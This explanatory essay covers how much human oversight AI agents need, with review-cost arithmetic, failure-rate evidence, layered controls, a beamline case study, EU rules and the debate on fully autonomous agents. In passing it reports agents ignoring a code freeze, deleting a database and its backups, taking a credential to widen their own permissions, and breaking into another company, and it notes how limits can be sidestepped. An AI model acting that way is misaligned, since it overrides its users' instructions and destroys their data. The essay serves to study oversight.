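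Reviewers might also catch more mistakes if they had less to review. In one mode of the coding tool Cursor, an automatic classifier checks actions that existing rules don't cover, and when it blocks one, the agent can often find a safer alternative. Cursor says only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. The company doesn't report how many dangerous actions users then catch, so it's plausible that fewer interruptions help them pay attention, but this hasn't been measured.

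The amount of human review needed can depend heavily on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. The second system probably needed less review because it gave better signals about which results to check. Both systems would need more review if the reviewers missed some errors.

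Bainbridge suggested, among other things, regularly practising the work by hand and designing machines so that their failures are obvious. The biologist could analyse one dataset a month herself. She could also require every report to open with a list of the data the agent left out, so that she sees "plate 7" before the 14 compounds.

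## How much oversight does each degree of autonomy require?

The less people check an agent's work before it takes effect, the more reliable the agent has to be. Rabanser and colleagues describe the person who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions as a backstop. The programmer can reject a bad suggestion and lose only a minute, which helps explain why these assistants became popular despite their mistakes. A customer service chatbot has no backstop, because its answers go straight to customers. In one of their examples, Air Canada's chatbot told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this, but a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's advice and ordered it to pay damages. So a 90% success rate could be fine for the coding assistant and much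 too low for the chatbot.

### When is a review worth what it costs?

Let q be the chance that a job still contains a serious error after any automatic checks, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and L the loss that catching it would avoid. A review pays for itself when

cost of review < q × d × L

A review is worth up to q × d × L, where q is the chance that the work contains a fault, d is the share of faults the reviewer catches, and L is the loss if a fault gets through. In the earlier calculation of whether the biologist should go home, d referred to the automatic checks, and a person was assumed to catch everything. If q is 5%, d is 60% and L is $2,000, a review is worth up to $60, or an hour of work at $60 an hour. If L is only $200, it is worth up to $6, or six minutes. If the reviewer catches only 39% of the faults, as people did in the October coding experiment, the review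 is worth up to $39 when L is $2,000 and $3.90 when L is $200.

L can differ greatly between agents with the same success rate. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder when it fails, while the other permanently deletes shared documents. L includes only losses that a review can still prevent, so reading an email before the agent sends it is worth much more than reading it afterwards.

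An agent's stated confidence can make review cheaper if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and makes five serious errors, four of them in the half where it was less confident. With d at 60% and L at $2,000, a review is worth $96 per job in that half and $24 in the other. If each review costs $40, the owner should check only the less confident half. Without the confidence signal, a review would be worth $60 on every job, and the owner would have to check all 100.

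Estimating q is still the hard part. For a decision like the one about plate 7, it might be 0.5% or 20%, so a review could be worth anywhere from $6 to $240. It can be easier to work out the break-even point. If a review costs $30, it pays whenever q is above 2.5%. The biologist may be able to say whether her agent gets more than one report in 40 badly wrong, even if she can't give an exact rate.

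The reviewer's catch rate, d, may also fall as the agent improves, because rare faults are harder to watch for. If q halves and d drops from 60% to 40%, a review is worth a third as much as before.

Catastrophic losses are a more serious problem for the rule. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss that would bankrupt the company. With d at 60%, a review is worth $300, so under the rule a $400 review isn't worth doing. But at 1,000 runs a year, the company has nearly a 10% chance of going bankrupt that year. The average loss is a poor guide when a single loss could end the company. Reviewing every run would still leave a risk of about 4% a year, so making the disastrous action impossible would be much better. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason.

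### How many clean runs are enough?

An owner who wants to remove the reviewer needs evidence that failures are rare. If the failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n

So after n clean runs, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If it were higher, a clean record that long would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the number of runs needed by more than half:

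| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Running an agent 3,000 times is often feasible because many copies can work at once, but judging whether each run succeeded may not be. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each report, 3,000 reports take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Experts also miss failures. If they notice only 39% of them and find none in 3,000 runs, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 390.

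The test runs also have to resemble the real work. Suppose one dataset in 200 has a problem like the one on plate 7. A test on 3,000 datasets would include about 15 with such a problem. Even if the agent handled all 15 correctly, its failure rate on such datasets could still be nearly one in five, though its overall failure rate looked low.

Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires a clear account of what counts as failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of these. An agent on the open web can meet pages and instructions that no tester thought of. Its owner may also replace the model every few months, and the count of runs without failure should then start again.

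### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators require more severe failures to be rarer, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Factories and chemical plants use Safety Integrity Levels, from the international standard IEC 61508, which set stricter targets where a dangerous failure would do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues give a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 for the strictest level, SIL 4, but the usual range for an emergency system that rarely has to act is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 each time it is needed.

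Counting clean flights could not establish the aviation target, because it would take 3 billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers rely partly on analysing how each component can fail and on separate layers of protection. If an agent attempts a forbidden deletion in one run in 1,000, and the permission system fails to block one such attempt in 1,000, data are lost in about one run in a million. Testing each layer takes 3,000 clean trials, compared with 3 million for testing the whole system directly.

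The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, unlike PocketOS's database and its backups, which one command deleted together.

Most agents don't need to meet anything like the aviation target. If an error costs $200, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means an expected loss of $2 per job. But an agent that can cause a disaster needs more evidence of safety than a few hundred successful runs, and most of that evidence will have to come from the controls around it.

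### Between approving everything and approving nothing

Besides reviewing an agent's work, an owner can limit what the agent is able to do. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* pairs constraining an agent's actions with requiring approval. The biologist could combine five kinds of control:

| Control | How she could use it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read the raw data but not change them, and it has no access to email | It misuses something it is allowed to touch |
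| Reversible actions | It saves each version of the analysis as a new file | Nobody notices that an old version was better |
| Automatic tests | A program checks for all 1,152 rows and ranks the compounds both with and without any excluded plate | A fault that nobody thought to test for |
| Checkpoints | The agent stops before ordering compounds or sharing results | She approves without reading carefully |
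| Spending limits | The run stops after $50 of computing | Many runs each stay below the limit |

In the cost rule, automatic tests lower q, while narrow permissions, reversible actions and spending limits lower L. A checkpoint can raise d, because she considers one important question instead of clicking through fifty trivial ones. With these controls, she can sleep while the agent works. The agent may still drop plate 7, but the second ranking will show whether that changed the list, and nobody will buy anything until she has read the list.

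Controls work better when software enforces them, as Replit's agent showed when it ignored a code freeze. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that may not refund more than $500 without a supervisor. The agent can break that rule by mistake if the rule appears only in its instructions. A payment system that enforces the rule would block a single $900 refund, though the agent might still issue two of $450. A daily limit for each customer would prevent that.

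A spending limit matters most when an agent handles money directly. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Giving the agent a $100 prepaid card instead limits the loss to $100.

An owner can relax these controls as evidence builds up. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated trial to live use. An agent that handles refunds, for example, could start by drafting them for a person to send, then send those under $50 itself, and get a higher limit after several thousand cases without errors. The higher limit needs its own evidence, though, since large refunds may involve more complicated complaints than small ones.

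### Who decided what at an X-ray beamline

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) shows how people, agents and ordinary software can share the decisions in real laboratory work. It describes three sessions at a beamline, a station where scientists fire an intense beam of X-rays at a sample. One scientist worked with a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 for more than 50 hours in total. They mapped films of tiny particles, mainly to find out how microscopic rods were packed in different parts of the films.

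| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| How far the motors may move | Fixed limits in the beamline's control system |
| Where to measure next, given a goal | An established statistical program |
| How to turn an X-ray image into numbers | Established analysis software |
| How to write and repair the code connecting these programs | Agents |
| What to look for, and when to change the goal | The scientist |
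| Whether to start a changed experiment | The scientist |

The language-model agents set up a loop in which three conventional programs repeatedly chose a position, took an image and analysed it. The agents weren't involved in every measurement, but stepped in to change or fix the loop. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new goal or search area, the first measurement under the new settings typically came 22 minutes later. Setting up even a basic experiment of this kind had previously taken about six hours.

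The researchers had a model read the complete message logs and identify who made each decision and caught each error. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the 1,633 decisions. Agents caught 335 of the 392 errors in the logs, and the scientist caught the other 57. Some of the errors the agents caught were the scientist's own, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

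Some of those 57 were errors that the agents had a chance to find earlier. For example, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the program wasn't applying it. Another time, the scientist saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of packing.

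Some requests for approval were not useful, such as when the agent that ran the instrument asked permission to change a sample's name slightly. Luthra and colleagues recommend accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and judgement calls. The scientist could also disconnect the agents immediately by closing the program that linked them to the beamline.

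This is a sensible division of work, but the study doesn't show that it is the best one. It covers one scientist and one beamline, and has no comparison sessions in which the agents worked alone. The logs also can't show how many errors everybody missed.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's main rule on oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The law sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

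The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but the same resemblance may fool both of them, which would lower that figure.

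Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the first group, whose rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

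The same regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology types for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this doesn't create separate rules for agents. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that ranks compounds for a biologist.

Two of Article 14's requirements look weak for agents. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a 20-hour course on AI didn't protect physicians from errors planted in ChatGPT's output. The law also requires a stop button or similar procedure, which would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database. The general requirement to match oversight to risk and autonomy is more useful, because it can cover permissions and delays as well as human monitoring.

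Official guidance on agents concentrates more on limiting access. In April, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2026), it advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict access controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. CyberScoop reports that the agencies think organisations can mostly apply existing security principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes the guidance as saying that agents' privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

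The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells federal departments that agents need stronger oversight and records that auditors can check. It also tells them to consult on whether existing rules for automated decisions apply.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In a paper written at the AI company Hugging Face, Mitchell and colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, shouldn't exist. Developers can foresee what an agent might do with a fixed set of tools and can block dangerous actions. An agent that writes new code can create security breaches that nobody foresaw, or combine harmless steps into something dangerous. It may also bypass the controls meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms in giving up all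 human control and no clear benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people with some control. Some researchers hope a fully autonomous general AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should still keep some control over any such system.

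The alternative is graduated autonomy, in which the permitted level depends on the job and the evidence. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates would work this way, and Article 14 also requires oversight to match the risk. On this view, whether an agent writes its own code matters less than what the code can reach. An agent that writes code all night on a copy of a dataset, with no internet access, can do little damage. One that asks permission for every command but has a key to the live database may be more dangerous, especially if its user approves nearly every request.

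The 1980 alarm fits this view too. A nuclear launch is irreversible and catastrophic, so it needs the strictest human control, but we can infer little from this about how much oversight an agent sorting spreadsheets needs.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Mitchell and colleagues define the top level of autonomy. Their table of agent types describes it as a model that creates and runs new code, which would include the biologist's agent and every modern coding agent. Their main definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a copy of the data. The broader definition would rule out much useful work, including the mathematical discoveries agents have made since the paper appeared. The narrower one fits those discoveries better, since people still chose the problems and OpenAI's agents searched a stored copy of the web.

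Mitchell and colleagues' best reply is that constraints can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Graduated autonomy also depends on somebody measuring the risk correctly, and 3,000 clean test runs may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a new situation. Owners have a financial reason to loosen controls on an agent with a good record, while their staff lose practice at spotting mistakes.

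These are strong reasons for caution when a failure could spread beyond the owner's systems or do permanent harm, but weaker reasons to ban unattended agents whose mistakes are easy to undo. Human review is also a limited safeguard, since reviewers miss many errors even when they have full authority to stop the work. A narrower ban on agents that can extend their own permissions or switch off the controls on them would be easier to defend. The PocketOS agent effectively extended its own permissions when it took a key from an unrelated file.
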